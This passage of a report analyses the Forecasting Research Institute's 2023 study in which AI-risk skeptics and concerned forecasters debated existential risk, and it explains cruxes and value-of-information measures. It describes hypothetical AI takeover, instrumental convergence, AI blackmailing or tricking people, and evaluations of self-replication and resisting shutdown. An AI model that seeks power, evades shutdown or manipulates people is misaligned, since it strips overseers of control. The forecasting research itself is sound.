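| Concerned median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The skeptics' median forecast rose while their mean fell, so it is unclear whether they moved toward the other side. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. Another raised theirs only to correct a typing error.

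The shift was clearer in the concerned group, where six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. If each of the six had been equally likely to move up or down, all six would have moved in the same direction only about 3% of the time. But they followed the same news and read the same forum, so their changes were not independent.

The reasons they gave mostly concerned recent news. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to respond. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because of growing public concern and a statement on AI risk signed by leading figures. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation and concluding that the EU and US would probably adopt some helpful rules. A third went from 25% to 20%, matching the group's medians, because influential people were taking the risk more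 seriously than expected.

These three lowered their forecasts by a combined 38 percentage points, about three-quarters of the whole group's total fall of about 51 points (the 4.6-point drop in the mean, times eleven people). Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, possibly from the discussions. Another had come to think an AI takeover without an existential catastrophe was more likely, and the last gave no reason.

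How much the gap narrowed depends on the scale used to measure it. In percentage points, it fell by 20%, from 24.9 to 19.88. But nearly all of any narrowing on this scale has to come from the concerned group, because the skeptics started so close to zero. If the skeptics had doubled their median forecast from 0.1% to 0.2%, the gap would have narrowed by only a tenth of a point.

Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, treat the two groups more evenly. Evidence that is twice as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not should double a person's odds, whatever those odds were before. It therefore adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds. The gap on this scale is the logarithm of the odds ratio:

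start: ln[(0.25/0.75) / (0.001/0.999)] = ln 333 = 5.81

end: ln[(0.20/0.80) / (0.0012/0.9988)] = ln 208 = 5.34

At the start, someone at the skeptics' median would have had to double their odds about 8.4 times to reach the concerned median. At the end, they would still have had to double them 7.7 times, a fall of 8%.

| Narrowing of the gap between medians | XPT, AI experts and superforecasters | 2023 study |
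|---|---|---|
| In percentage points | 2.88 (52%) | 5.02 (20%) |
| In log-odds | 0.45 (18%) | 0.47 (8%) |

Measured in log-odds, the gap between the two sides' medians narrowed by almost the same amount in both projects. The comparison is rough because the participants and the question were different and many experts dropped out of the XPT. Still, if lack of contact had been the main reason the XPT groups kept disagreeing, closer contact should have narrowed the gap more than it did.

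### What the two groups agreed on

FRI also surveyed participants about a wider range of futures. The survey defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. Doubts about whether AI will become that capable therefore can't explain the gap between the two groups in this study.

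The next table shows median forecasts for each outcome by 2100. Well-being means how people in the median country rate their lives from 0 to 10. That score was about 5.7 in 2020–2022.

| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or side effect | 0.01% | 3% |
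| AI more than halves the population, without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly through human misuse of AI | 4% | 2% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly through AI itself | 2.5% | 1% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being from 4 to 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
| Powerful AI developed but not widely used | 20.4% | 4% |
| Powerful AI not developed | 10% | 12% |

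The two sides disagreed most about AI causing extinction by itself. Their medians differed by a factor of several hundred for intentional extinction by AI, compared with about 18 for deliberate misuse by people. Skeptics were more worried than the concerned group about AI making life miserable without killing most people.

The concerned group also thought the best outcome was nearly three times as likely as the skeptics did, so calling them pessimists and the skeptics optimists is misleading. Concerned participants expected AI to transform the world, for better or worse, while skeptics gave more probability to futures in which life stays within its familiar range or people hardly use powerful AI.

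FRI then grouped the first six outcomes in the table and asked when, if ever, one of them would happen.

| First six outcomes combined | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% implies that the skeptics saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years and the concerned group a 40% chance. Adding the first three rows gives 39.6% and 39%. The results differ because medians of different answers don't have to add up to 100%, but the groups are close by either method.

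Rosenberg and colleagues call this substantial evidence that the groups disagree less about longer periods and a broader set of outcomes. But FRI ran this survey only once, so it can't show whether discussion brought the groups closer on these questions or they had agreed all along.

The two groups also fear different outcomes, even though their totals are similar. If one adds each group's median forecasts for the six outcomes before 2100, extinction makes up less than 1% of the skeptics' total and about two-thirds of the concerned group's. Most of the rest of the skeptics' total is low well-being. A government that wanted to prevent what the skeptics fear might start by limiting surveillance and other misuse of AI, while one that shared the concerned group's fears would start by keeping AI systems under control.

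Some skeptics thought even their own forecasts were high enough to justify action. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. People who disagree greatly about the probability can therefore support many of the same precautions.

### When AI would take over from humans

In the survey, participants also estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never".

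FRI held follow-up calls with three skeptics, partly to find out why they expected such a long delay after powerful AI arrived. It identified several reasons from these calls and the written explanations. AI might do 95% of cognitive tasks and still need people for the rest, much as self-driving cars have struggled with unusual situations. Physical skills, which a system would need to take control of resources, may take longer to develop than intellectual ones. AI developers could also run out of useful training data, or society could decide that some systems are too costly or dangerous to use.

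Concerned participants thought the delay could be short. They argued that once AI matches human researchers, it can speed up the development of better AI. They also argued that it wouldn't need robots to act in the world, because it could get people to work for it by paying, tricking or blackmailing them.

The 405-year gap may partly reflect different readings of the question. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people chose to follow AI advisers that served their interests, or gradually merged with machines. Someone who counts these cases could give a much earlier date than someone who doesn't, even if both expect the same events. Some participants said they wouldn't necessarily regard the change as bad.

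The two sides also disagreed about what a powerful AI would try to do. Many arguments for concern rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will all tend to seek resources, avoid being switched off and remove obstacles, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Concerned participants thought this would probably lead AI to harm humanity. Skeptics accepted that this was possible but saw no evidence that it was likely. They argued that deception and violence take resources and carry risks, and that developers would train AI on human writing and values. One skeptic compared humans to cockroaches, which people kill in their kitchens but don't try to exterminate.

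### How far to trust an argument with many steps

Skeptics tended to see extinction as the end of a long chain of events. Someone has to build a superintelligent AI, it has to acquire harmful goals, people have to fail to stop it, and it has to kill nearly everyone. If each step has a 20% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, which is close to the skeptics' final median.

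Concerned participants often applied the same reasoning to survival. For humanity to survive, researchers have to learn how to control advanced AI, companies have to use those methods, and governments have to stop anyone who won't. If each step has a 93% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 0.93³, or about 80%. That leaves about a 20% chance of catastrophe, which matches the concerned group's final median.

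Both calculations are valid and would give the same answer if the probabilities for every step were accurate. In practice, people who list the steps to extinction have to justify each failure, while people who list the steps to survival have to justify each success. A concerned participant, whom FRI calls Teshi, described the two habits as "default-success" and "default-failure".

One skeptic's numbers show how much the other steps can lower a forecast. The participant FRI calls Gus gave a 15% chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction, and thought some fellow skeptics would find this too high. Yet Gus put the total risk by 2100 at 0.5%. Together, these figures imply a chance of no more than about 3% (0.5% divided by 15%) that such an AI will exist by 2100 and could succeed if it tried. A concerned participant who persuaded Gus that the AI would certainly seek extinction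 would therefore raise the forecast only to about 3%, unless they also changed Gus's mind about when such an AI will arrive or how hard it is to kill everyone.

The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Skeptics thought the world is too complicated for theories about the future to work out as expected, and one compared fears about AI to fears about the year 2000 computer bug. Skeptics preferred to start from how quickly societies have changed in the past and wait for real examples of dangerous AI. Concerned participants answered that past rates are a poor guide to something without precedent. When they did look to history, they often chose the arrival of humans on new continents, which led to the extinction of many large mammals.

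Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill off humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, or that humans will keep living safely alongside something smarter than themselves.

### How far the study answers the critics

Alexander's objection is hard to maintain for these eleven skeptics. They had already taken part in the XPT, and they then spent a median of 80 hours on AI risk, read the case for concern and questioned specialists. Their median forecast rose by 0.02 percentage points. Other superforecasters may not have reacted the same way. Most would have met the 1% limit, since their XPT median was 0.38%, but FRI also favored people with well-argued explanations, who may be harder to persuade than those who have thought less about their answers.

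The study only partly answers McCluskey. The concerned group included specialists whom Open Philanthropy staff had recommended or approved, but most of the skeptics were still generalists. When asked to forecast the price of computing power, one skeptic said they were "operating completely outside of my area of expertise". FRI also chose the concerned participants because they were worried about AI, so the study provides little evidence about the many machine learning researchers who are less worried. A debate between worried and unworried specialists would better separate technical knowledge from attitude.

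Laird got the calls he had wanted, but they produced little agreement. A few hours is a short time to change a view formed over years, and Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that future projects could last longer and bring people together in person.

Open Philanthropy paid for the study, helped choose the concerned group, recommended reading for the skeptics and supplied one of the specialists who answered questions. The skeptics had no equivalent chance to choose the concerned group's reading. Any bias from this would probably have helped the concerned group make its case, so it can't explain why the skeptics barely moved. It is a bigger problem for the concerned group's own figures. Open Philanthropy's staff are likely to recommend people whose work they know and respect, and those people may be more worried than AI safety researchers in general, or worried for different reasons.

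News from that spring could have brought the groups closer without any discussion, so the 8% narrowing in log-odds may overstate the project's effect. FRI could have measured that effect by randomly choosing half of the participants to start two months later and comparing the two halves' forecasts before the later half started.

At the end, FRI asked participants for the three best arguments on each side and compared each group's own arguments with its opponents' version of them. As FRI grouped the arguments, skeptics reproduced five of the concerned group's six main ones, missing the argument that survival requires many things to go right. Concerned participants reproduced four of the skeptics' six. They missed the lack of evidence that AI would want to harm people and the view that 2100 is too soon, though some individual answers touched on both points. The missing arguments concern timing,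 goals and long chains of events, which were the subjects the groups disagreed about most.

FRI's staff made these comparisons themselves and knew who had written each answer. A stricter test would have mixed the answers together and asked participants to pick out the ones their own side had written. Seven of the eleven skeptics and six of the eleven concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, but some people on both sides complained of being misunderstood. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" when they present the results, which is a better description than the "strong" they use in their conclusion.

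A person can also repeat an argument accurately without seeing why others find it convincing. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that this deeper understanding may take longer than eight weeks. But some skeptics seem to have understood the arguments and rejected them anyway. Gus followed the case for instrumental convergence but had concluded, after discussing similar thought experiments at college, that such arguments deserve a high degree of skepticism. Hearing the argument again would probably not have persuaded Gus, but seeing a real AI system behave as the theory predicts might have.

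## Which near-term events would change the two sides' minds?

FRI asked the participants in its 2023 study to find events that could happen by 2030 and would change their forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The best question for bringing the skeptical and concerned participants closer together was whether evaluators will find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant. Most of the other questions mattered to only one group, and several popular ones, such as near-term economic growth, mattered to neither.

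### From 250 ideas to four questions

Participants suggested cruxes in their video calls and on the forum, and FRI added ideas of its own. Rosenberg and colleagues count about 250 in all. Every two weeks, FRI picked about 11 of the most promising, turned them into forecasting questions and asked everyone for a "flash" forecast, which was meant to take ten minutes. This produced 33 questions. FRI then wrote four more careful questions and asked participants to spend about an hour on each:

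- Will METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals, or a similar project find the three capabilities described above?
- Will AI cause two large disasters within three years, the second worse than the first?
- Will the US government adopt at least five of twelve AI policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy?
- Will world output in some year exceed its previous peak by more than 15%?

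The last question runs to 2070, and the others end in 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

FRI also considered ideas from AI experts it had interviewed for a separate project, described in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that probability. In some cases, they assumed that an earlier event had already happened. Linking the events this way produces a branching diagram called a conditional tree.

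The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. One is whether AI systems will take over important administrative powers in some country by 2030. Several events would count, such as AI preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year.

Eight superforecasters rated the questions. The researchers compared 13 of the questions from the interviews with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Among questions ending in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative about extinction (*p* = 0.025). But the platform questions were not very informative. The best one gave the superforecasters only 0.28% of the information they would get from learning whether AI causes extinction, compared with 3.55% for the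 question about administrative powers. The comparison also favored the interview questions because platforms choose questions that are interesting in themselves and don't try to find indicators of extinction.

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series on the forecasting website Metaculus, FRI invites anyone to forecast AI-caused extinction and four of the most informative indicators, then to forecast extinction again assuming that each indicator does or does not occur. Interviewing two dozen people and writing 75 questions takes a lot of work, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest fewer questions per interview, or help from language models, for most future uses.

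### Measuring how much one person would learn

An alarming event can be a poor crux if it is very unlikely. A participant who would raise their forecast tenfold after an event, but thinks the event almost impossible, can expect to learn very little by waiting to see whether it happens. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore measure each question's value of information (VOI), which combines the size of each possible change in the forecast with the probability of that change.

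Call the current forecast of catastrophe *p*, the chance of the crux event *c*, and the forecast of catastrophe if the event happens *y*. The forecast if it does not happen, *n*, follows from the other three:

*n* = (*p* − *c* × *y*) / (1 − *c*)

The size of a change from *p* to a new forecast *x* is

*K*(*x*, *p*) = *x* × log(*x*/*p*) + (1 − *x*) × log[(1 − *x*)/(1 − *p*)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability forecasts. It is the improvement in their logarithmic score that someone who now believes *x* expects from reporting *x* instead of *p*. VOI is the average over the two possible answers:

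VOI = *c* × *K*(*y*, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × *K*(*n*, *p*)

In FRI's example, an imaginary forecaster called Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, her forecast of catastrophe would rise to 28%. If it does not, her forecast must fall to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28)/0.65, or 15.7%.

With logarithms to base 10, the rise from 20% to 28% is worth

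0.28 × log(1.4) + 0.72 × log(0.9) = 0.0409 − 0.0329 = 0.0080

The same calculation for the fall to 15.7% gives 0.0027. Alice's VOI is therefore 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045.

A question whose answer settled whether AI causes a catastrophe would remove all of Alice's uncertainty and have a VOI of 0.217, the maximum possible for her. Her crux has about 2.1% of that value. By this measure it is a good crux, similar to the concerned group's best questions, although it would change her forecast by only eight points in one direction or about four in the other.

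FRI chose a logarithmic measure because it considers a change from 0.1% to 0.2% more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

### Why someone at 0.1% can't expect to move far

A consistent forecaster's probability today is the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance that events, by 2030 or later, will raise their forecast to 1%. A higher chance would put the average above 0.1% even if their forecast fell to zero in every other case. By the same reasoning, they can give at most a 0.5% chance of reaching 20%, the concerned group's final median.

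During the project, one skeptic thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. "Then the obvious occurred to me: maybe that means my forecast is too low." They immediately raised it tenfold, though only from one in 100 million to one in ten million.

The limit is much looser for the concerned group. Someone who puts the risk at 25% could, without contradiction, see up to a 75% chance that their estimate will fall to 0.1% by 2030, if it would otherwise rise to nearly 100%. So small expected changes among the skeptics are not evidence of stubbornness.

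Expressing each crux's VOI as a share of the forecaster's maximum makes the two groups easier to compare. Someone with the skeptics' median answers on the METR question puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% now and sees a 1% chance that evaluators find the three capabilities. Their forecast would rise to 1% if evaluators find them and fall to only 0.09% if they don't. The VOI is about 0.00006, roughly a seventieth of Alice's. But this person's maximum is only 0.0034, so their VOI is 1.8% of it, almost as large a share as Alice's. Relative to their uncertainty, both would change their minds by similar amounts.

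### Measuring whether two people would agree more

A question can be informative for both sides and still leave them equally far apart. FRI's second measure, the value of discrimination (VOD), is the disagreement between two people now minus the disagreement they can expect once they know the answer. FRI calls a question with a positive VOD a convergent crux, because the answer should bring the two people closer, and one with a negative VOD a divergent crux, because the answer should push them further apart.

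To measure disagreement, FRI adds the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. For two forecasts *a* and *b*, the sum simplifies to

*D* = (*a* − *b*) × {log[*a*/(1 − *a*)] − log[*b*/(1 − *b*)]}

which is the gap in probabilities times the gap in log-odds. Because the two people may also disagree about the chance of the crux event, FRI combines their answers by taking the geometric mean of their odds.

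Whether AGI arrives would be a very good convergent crux for two people who put the risk of catastrophe at 60% and 1% but would both say 60% if it arrived. They disagree only about whether it will arrive, which the first thinks is 99% likely and the second 1%. Their disagreement is now 1.28, and it would be zero if AGI arrived and about 1.53 if it didn't. Their combined probability that AGI arrives is 50%, so the expected disagreement is 0.77, a fall of 40%.

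The METR question is the study's best example of a convergent crux. When FRI ranked pairs of participants by how much this question would reduce their disagreement, the middle pair was a skeptic and a concerned participant, whom it calls Blake and Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the capabilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
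| Catastrophe, if evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The combined chance of a positive finding is 22.2%. By the formula above, *D* is 0.493 now and would be 0.696 after a positive finding and 0.401 otherwise. Its expected value is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or 0.466, which is 5.35% lower than now.

Rosenberg and colleagues apply this 5.35% to the 22.7-point gap and report that it would shrink to 21.5 points, but this calculation mixes two scales. Weighting the two gaps in the table directly gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. By either method, the question is expected to narrow the gap by about one percentage point.

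Blake's forecast barely moves, and a positive finding would push the pair further apart. They come closer in expectation because Yael would become less worried if 2030 arrived without such a finding, and because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does. If Blake had also put the chance of a finding at 31.5%, Yael's two possible forecasts would average 22.9%, where Yael started, and the expected gap in percentage points would not change. In general, two people who agree on the chance of an event can't expect it to bring their forecasts closer together, however much each would learn from it.

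The question expected to increase disagreement the most was whether, by 2030, at least three of five AI alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) will say they have halved their estimates of AI existential risk.

The middle pair was Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, and Claire, a skeptic at 0.0000001%. Riley gave the event a 20% chance and would drop to 15% if it happened, which implies a rise to 33.8% if it didn't. Claire gave it a 1% chance and wouldn't change her forecast either way. Their combined chance is only 4.8%, so the event probably won't happen, and Riley will end up more worried while Claire's forecast stays the same. FRI's measure of disagreement therefore rises by 10.3%. Weighting the gap in each outcome by the combined chance gives an expected gap of about 32.9 points, up from 30.

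Claire's figure is the same as one skeptic's initial forecast, which turned out to be a typing error and was later corrected to 0.0001%. Using the corrected number changes the increase only from 10.3% to 10.8%.

These cases suggest a way to predict which questions will bring the groups closer together. The concerned group changes its forecasts more than the skeptics do. If its members expect a bad sign that skeptics consider unlikely, the combined odds favor its absence, which should make the concerned group less worried. When the expected sign is a good one, its likely absence should make them more worried. Muehlhauser's policies are an example of such a good sign. In the quick version of the question, the concerned group's median chance that the government would adopt at least four of them was 65%, and the skeptics' was 15%. Every concerned participant said that adoption would lower their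 forecast, and by FRI's measure, disagreement rises by 7.1% for the middle pair.

### Which questions mattered to whom

The table shows how much of the maximum possible information each question would give the median member of each group. All of these questions end in 2030.

| Event | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the five alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0.00% |
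| Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia formally declare war and remain at war for a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| METR or a similar project finds the three dangerous capabilities | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters give at least a 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |
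| AI changes or heavily influences a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The concerned group cared most about alignment. Its median forecast would fall from 25% to 2% if experts agreed on a solution, though the group gave this only a 5% chance. The skeptics also gave it a 5% chance, but it would not change their forecast. They wanted to see whether anyone could build something capable of killing everybody, and whether real AI systems would seek power. War between major powers would raise the concerned group's median to 40% and double the skeptics' to 0.2%, though the skeptics thought such a war only 2% likely.

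The METR question is the only one in the table that ranks fairly high for both sides. It or its quick version was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The next best question, about an AI that writes and releases better AI software without permission, was best for seven.

Participants interpreted a positive METR finding differently. One concerned participant would raise their forecast by ten percentage points because dangerous AI would be closer. Another would worry slightly less because it would be reassuring to have evaluators good enough to catch this behavior by 2030. A third thought the finding would bring both danger and a stronger policy response, and couldn't tell which would matter more. The concerned group's median forecast would stay at 25% after a positive finding and fall to 22.8% if evaluators found nothing.

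Among the questions ending in 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If the median XPT superforecaster's estimate reached 5%, the median skeptic's would rise to 1%. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's would fall to 6%. Each group gave less weight to the people the other side trusted. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said the result would make no difference. One of them, unconvinced by the researchers now, saw no obvious reason to follow them if they changed their minds, and said it would depend on why they did.

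Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mostly treat a change in their peers' views as a sign of important new evidence, but acknowledge that some may simply conform. Either way, the result is less useful than it looks because it doesn't identify the evidence that would persuade those peers. It is also partly circular for the skeptics, since most of them belong to the group whose median the question is about.

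The skeptics also don't defer to their peers completely. The median skeptic gave a 5% chance that superforecasters' forecast would reach 5%. A skeptic who planned to adopt that new forecast in full should already be at 0.25% or more (5% of 5%), well above the skeptics' median forecast.

For six questions, the median value of information (VOI) was zero in both groups, meaning the answers would not move the median member of either group. These questions included whether AI would write published academic reviews and popular apps by itself, whether Republicans and Democrats would split over AI as a priority, and whether the US would require tests before companies release AI systems. The median VOI for the testing question was zero even though it produced one of the study's largest disagreements about the near future, with the concerned group giving an 80% chance and the skeptics 10%.

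US growth of 4% a year also left both medians unchanged. More than half of each group thought it irrelevant to AI risk, partly because the economy grew that fast in the late 1990s without advanced AI. It could also be evidence of either higher or lower risk, since fast growth might mean that AI is powerful or that people have learned to control it.

Growth above 15% would be harder to explain without AI, and the question about it was the concerned group's most informative, with 8.93% of the maximum. But neither side agreed internally on what such growth would mean. Of the 22 participants, ten would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four would stay the same. Within the concerned group, six said such growth would lower the risk and five said it would raise it. The concerned group's median probability of such growth by 2070 was 43%, against 2% for the skeptics.

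Some events would change participants' forecasts a great deal, but the expected change is small because participants think the events unlikely. The skeptics gave only a 0.25% chance that AI would cause two escalating disasters, but if it did, their median forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. A large fall in AI investment would lower it from 0.1% to 0.05%. Questions about such events are still useful to a government deciding what to watch for.

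### How reliable the rankings are

With eleven people in each group, one or two unusual answers can change a median. To see how much this affected the rankings, FRI recalculated them using many random samples of eleven drawn from the original participants, allowing repeats. The concerned group's top questions stayed near the top almost every time. The skeptics' best question beat each of the others in about 75% of samples, but the order of most questions below the first few was largely noise.

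FRI also asked two of the questions twice, in a quick version and a longer one, and the answers differed. On the METR question, the concerned group's median chance of a positive finding was 40% in the quick version and 25% in the longer one, while the skeptics' median share of the maximum information rose from 0.05% to 0.90%. Answers to the question about escalating disasters changed even more. The concerned group's median forecast after two such disasters was 37% in the quick version and 17% in the longer one, so the same event increased their worry in the first and reduced it in the second. Participants may have thought harder about how governments would respond, or slightly different people may have answered.

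Each participant's own best question looks better than the group results. The best question gave 5.29% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and 9.53% for the median skeptic. For a concerned participant whose forecast is 25%, 5.29% is like a question with a 20% chance of "yes", where "yes" would lower the forecast to 6.2% and "no" would raise it to 29.7%. Both medians are probably too high, because picking the best of more than 30 hurried answers favors answers that random error has inflated.

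Participants never stated what they would believe if an event did not happen. FRI calculated it from their other answers, a method that can turn small errors into large ones. Suppose someone's forecast is 25% and they think an event is 80% likely. If they say the event would leave their forecast at 25%, their calculated forecast without the event is also 25%. If they say the event would raise it to 28%, the calculated forecast is 13%. A three-point difference in a ten-minute guess therefore changes the calculated answer by twelve points.

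The skeptics' median forecast was 0.1%. At the median, they gave extinction-capable technology a 20% chance and said it would raise their forecast to 0.75%. One person couldn't consistently give all three answers, because a 20% chance of a 0.75% risk already contributes 0.15%, more than the whole forecast. But the medians probably come from different people, so individual skeptics may not have contradicted themselves.

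FRI asked participants to assume that a question had resolved positively and then forecast the risk of catastrophe again. Participants could have imagined changing only that event, or they could have considered what kind of world would produce it. For example, strict AI regulation might reduce risk by itself, but its passage might also mean that something frightening had happened first. A participant could therefore support regulation and still become more worried on hearing that it had passed.

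Rosenberg and colleagues conclude from the written explanations that most participants considered what kind of world would produce a given event. One participant said it would be reassuring if humanity survived a year of 15% growth, because people would probably have already built superhuman AI without dying. The results therefore show which events participants would treat as signals, but not which policies they think would make the world safer.

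Participants may also imagine different events when they read the same question. If it asks about an AI that resists being shut down, a concerned participant might picture one that defies governments, while a skeptic might picture a harmless case that only technically fits the description. They could then predict very different changes in their own views, even if they would react the same way to the same actual event.

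FRI asked about one event at a time, so nobody knows how participants would react to a combination. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% after a positive METR finding, and from 0.1% to 1.3% after two escalating disasters. If the finding and the disasters were independent evidence, together they would multiply the odds by about 130 and raise the forecast to 12%, most of the way to the concerned group's final median. If both showed the same thing, that AI is dangerous and poorly controlled, the forecast might stay near 1.3%.

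For the same reason, adding up the small effects of single cruxes can't show how much of the disagreement near-term events explain. The post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that one forecaster instead take the whole structure of another's reasoning and fill in their own probabilities. That could show how events relate to each other, though it would take longer than answering a list of separate questions.

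### What the wording requires as of late 2026

A question can resolve "yes" at any time before its deadline, but it usually can't resolve "no" until 2030. Some questions, including the one on whether XPT superforecasters have changed their minds, can't resolve early either way because they depend on a survey in 2030. Panels at Open Philanthropy or specially chosen experts decide several others, so a news report that seems to meet the criteria doesn't officially resolve them.

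| Question | Concerned | Skeptics | What a "yes" requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR finding | 25% | 1% | An evaluator concludes that leading models have all three capabilities |
| Shutdown after power-seeking | 30% | 5% | Developers try to disable or destroy a model that cost at least $10 million, after it shows a listed behavior |
| Mathematics | 10% | 20% | AI is responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem |
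| Forecasting | 33% | 19% | In 2030, an AI system beats the median of ten superforecasters on 100 questions |
| Large disaster | 17% | 3% | AI causes more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage within three days |
| Six-month pause | 5% | 3% | Enforced international agreements halt research on AI capabilities |

The percentages are each group's median chance of a "yes".

**METR's question and tests by other bodies.** An evaluator must conclude that models can plan their own replication, obtain resources and resist being shut down outside a controlled environment, based on demonstrations in the real world or in tests that closely resemble it. A high score on long software tasks would not count, nor would success at only one of the three. For example, an AI agent that breaks out of a test environment and hacks into a company may have shown that it can obtain resources, but it has not necessarily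 copied itself or resisted a shutdown.

A similar project could reach the conclusion instead of METR. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, could count as one if a panel agreed. If several projects disagreed, experts would decide what most of the projects believed.

The part about shutdown is the most open to dispute. An AI could survive the loss of one rented cloud account by running spare copies on several others, but hiding inside other organizations' secure computers would be much harder. Under the rules, the evaluator decides what counts as effective, so one could answer "yes" long before another would. A skeptic whom FRI calls James anticipated a result that met the criteria "but only barely" and said it would not persuade him or her that disaster was likely.

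**Shutdown after power-seeking.** The list of behaviors includes taking over large amounts of computing power, manipulating people into acting for the AI, and hacking, provided the AI does these things autonomously. An agent that attacks an outside organization without instructions would fit the first half of the question. The second half is harder to judge, because a developer that stops the agent, pauses training or cancels a release limits what the model can do but has not clearly tried to "disable or destroy" it. A panel could accept such a response, or it could require the developer to delete the model or shut it off permanently.

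Hacking incidents would have to be far more destructive to count as a large disaster. FRI's longer version of the question on escalating disasters also excluded falls in a company's market value and counted only economic damage. For an event to count, more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would have to believe that it would not have happened without AI developed after 2022.

**Mathematics.** Solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe how fluids move, would qualify. The proof would have to be correct, and a panel would have to agree that someone had found its key parts by prompting an AI system. A company's announcement of a solution would not be enough. The gold-medal results at the 2025 Olympiad don't count, and neither would hundreds of new proofs of lesser-known results.

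A clear "yes" would be a major event in the history of mathematics, but it would do little to settle the dispute over whether AI will kill everyone. The skeptics thought a "yes" more likely than the concerned group did. Their median forecast of catastrophe would be 0.12% after a "yes" and 0.10% otherwise, while the concerned group's would be 20% after a "yes" and 23.75% otherwise.

FRI concluded in July 2026 that AI models were probably level with superforecasters on ForecastBench. That is relevant to the forecasting question but doesn't answer it, because a "yes" requires AI to be more accurate than superforecasters in 2030, on 100 questions, half of which must lack the long data series that make base rates easy to calculate. If AI keeps improving, "yes" looks much more likely than either group thought in 2023, but this was another weak crux. Knowing the answer would give the median concerned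 participant 0.20% of the maximum information and the median skeptic none.

The question about a six-month pause requires international agreements that stop research. The US government's suspension of foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 does not meet that condition, because it was one government's restriction on who could use the models. A voluntary pause by a company would not meet it either.

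McCaslin and colleagues propose going back to their forecasters as questions begin to resolve in 2030, to see whether they change their minds as they said they would. A similar check on the 2023 participants could start as soon as any crux has clearly happened. For instance, if evaluators report the three capabilities, the median skeptic's forecast should rise to about 1%, based on their 2023 answers. Someone who stays at 0.1% might have learned reassuring things since 2023, or might have been wrong then about what would persuade them. To distinguish these explanations, FRI would need to ask each person whether they accept that the event happened, whether it was the kind they had imagined, and what else has changed their forecast since.

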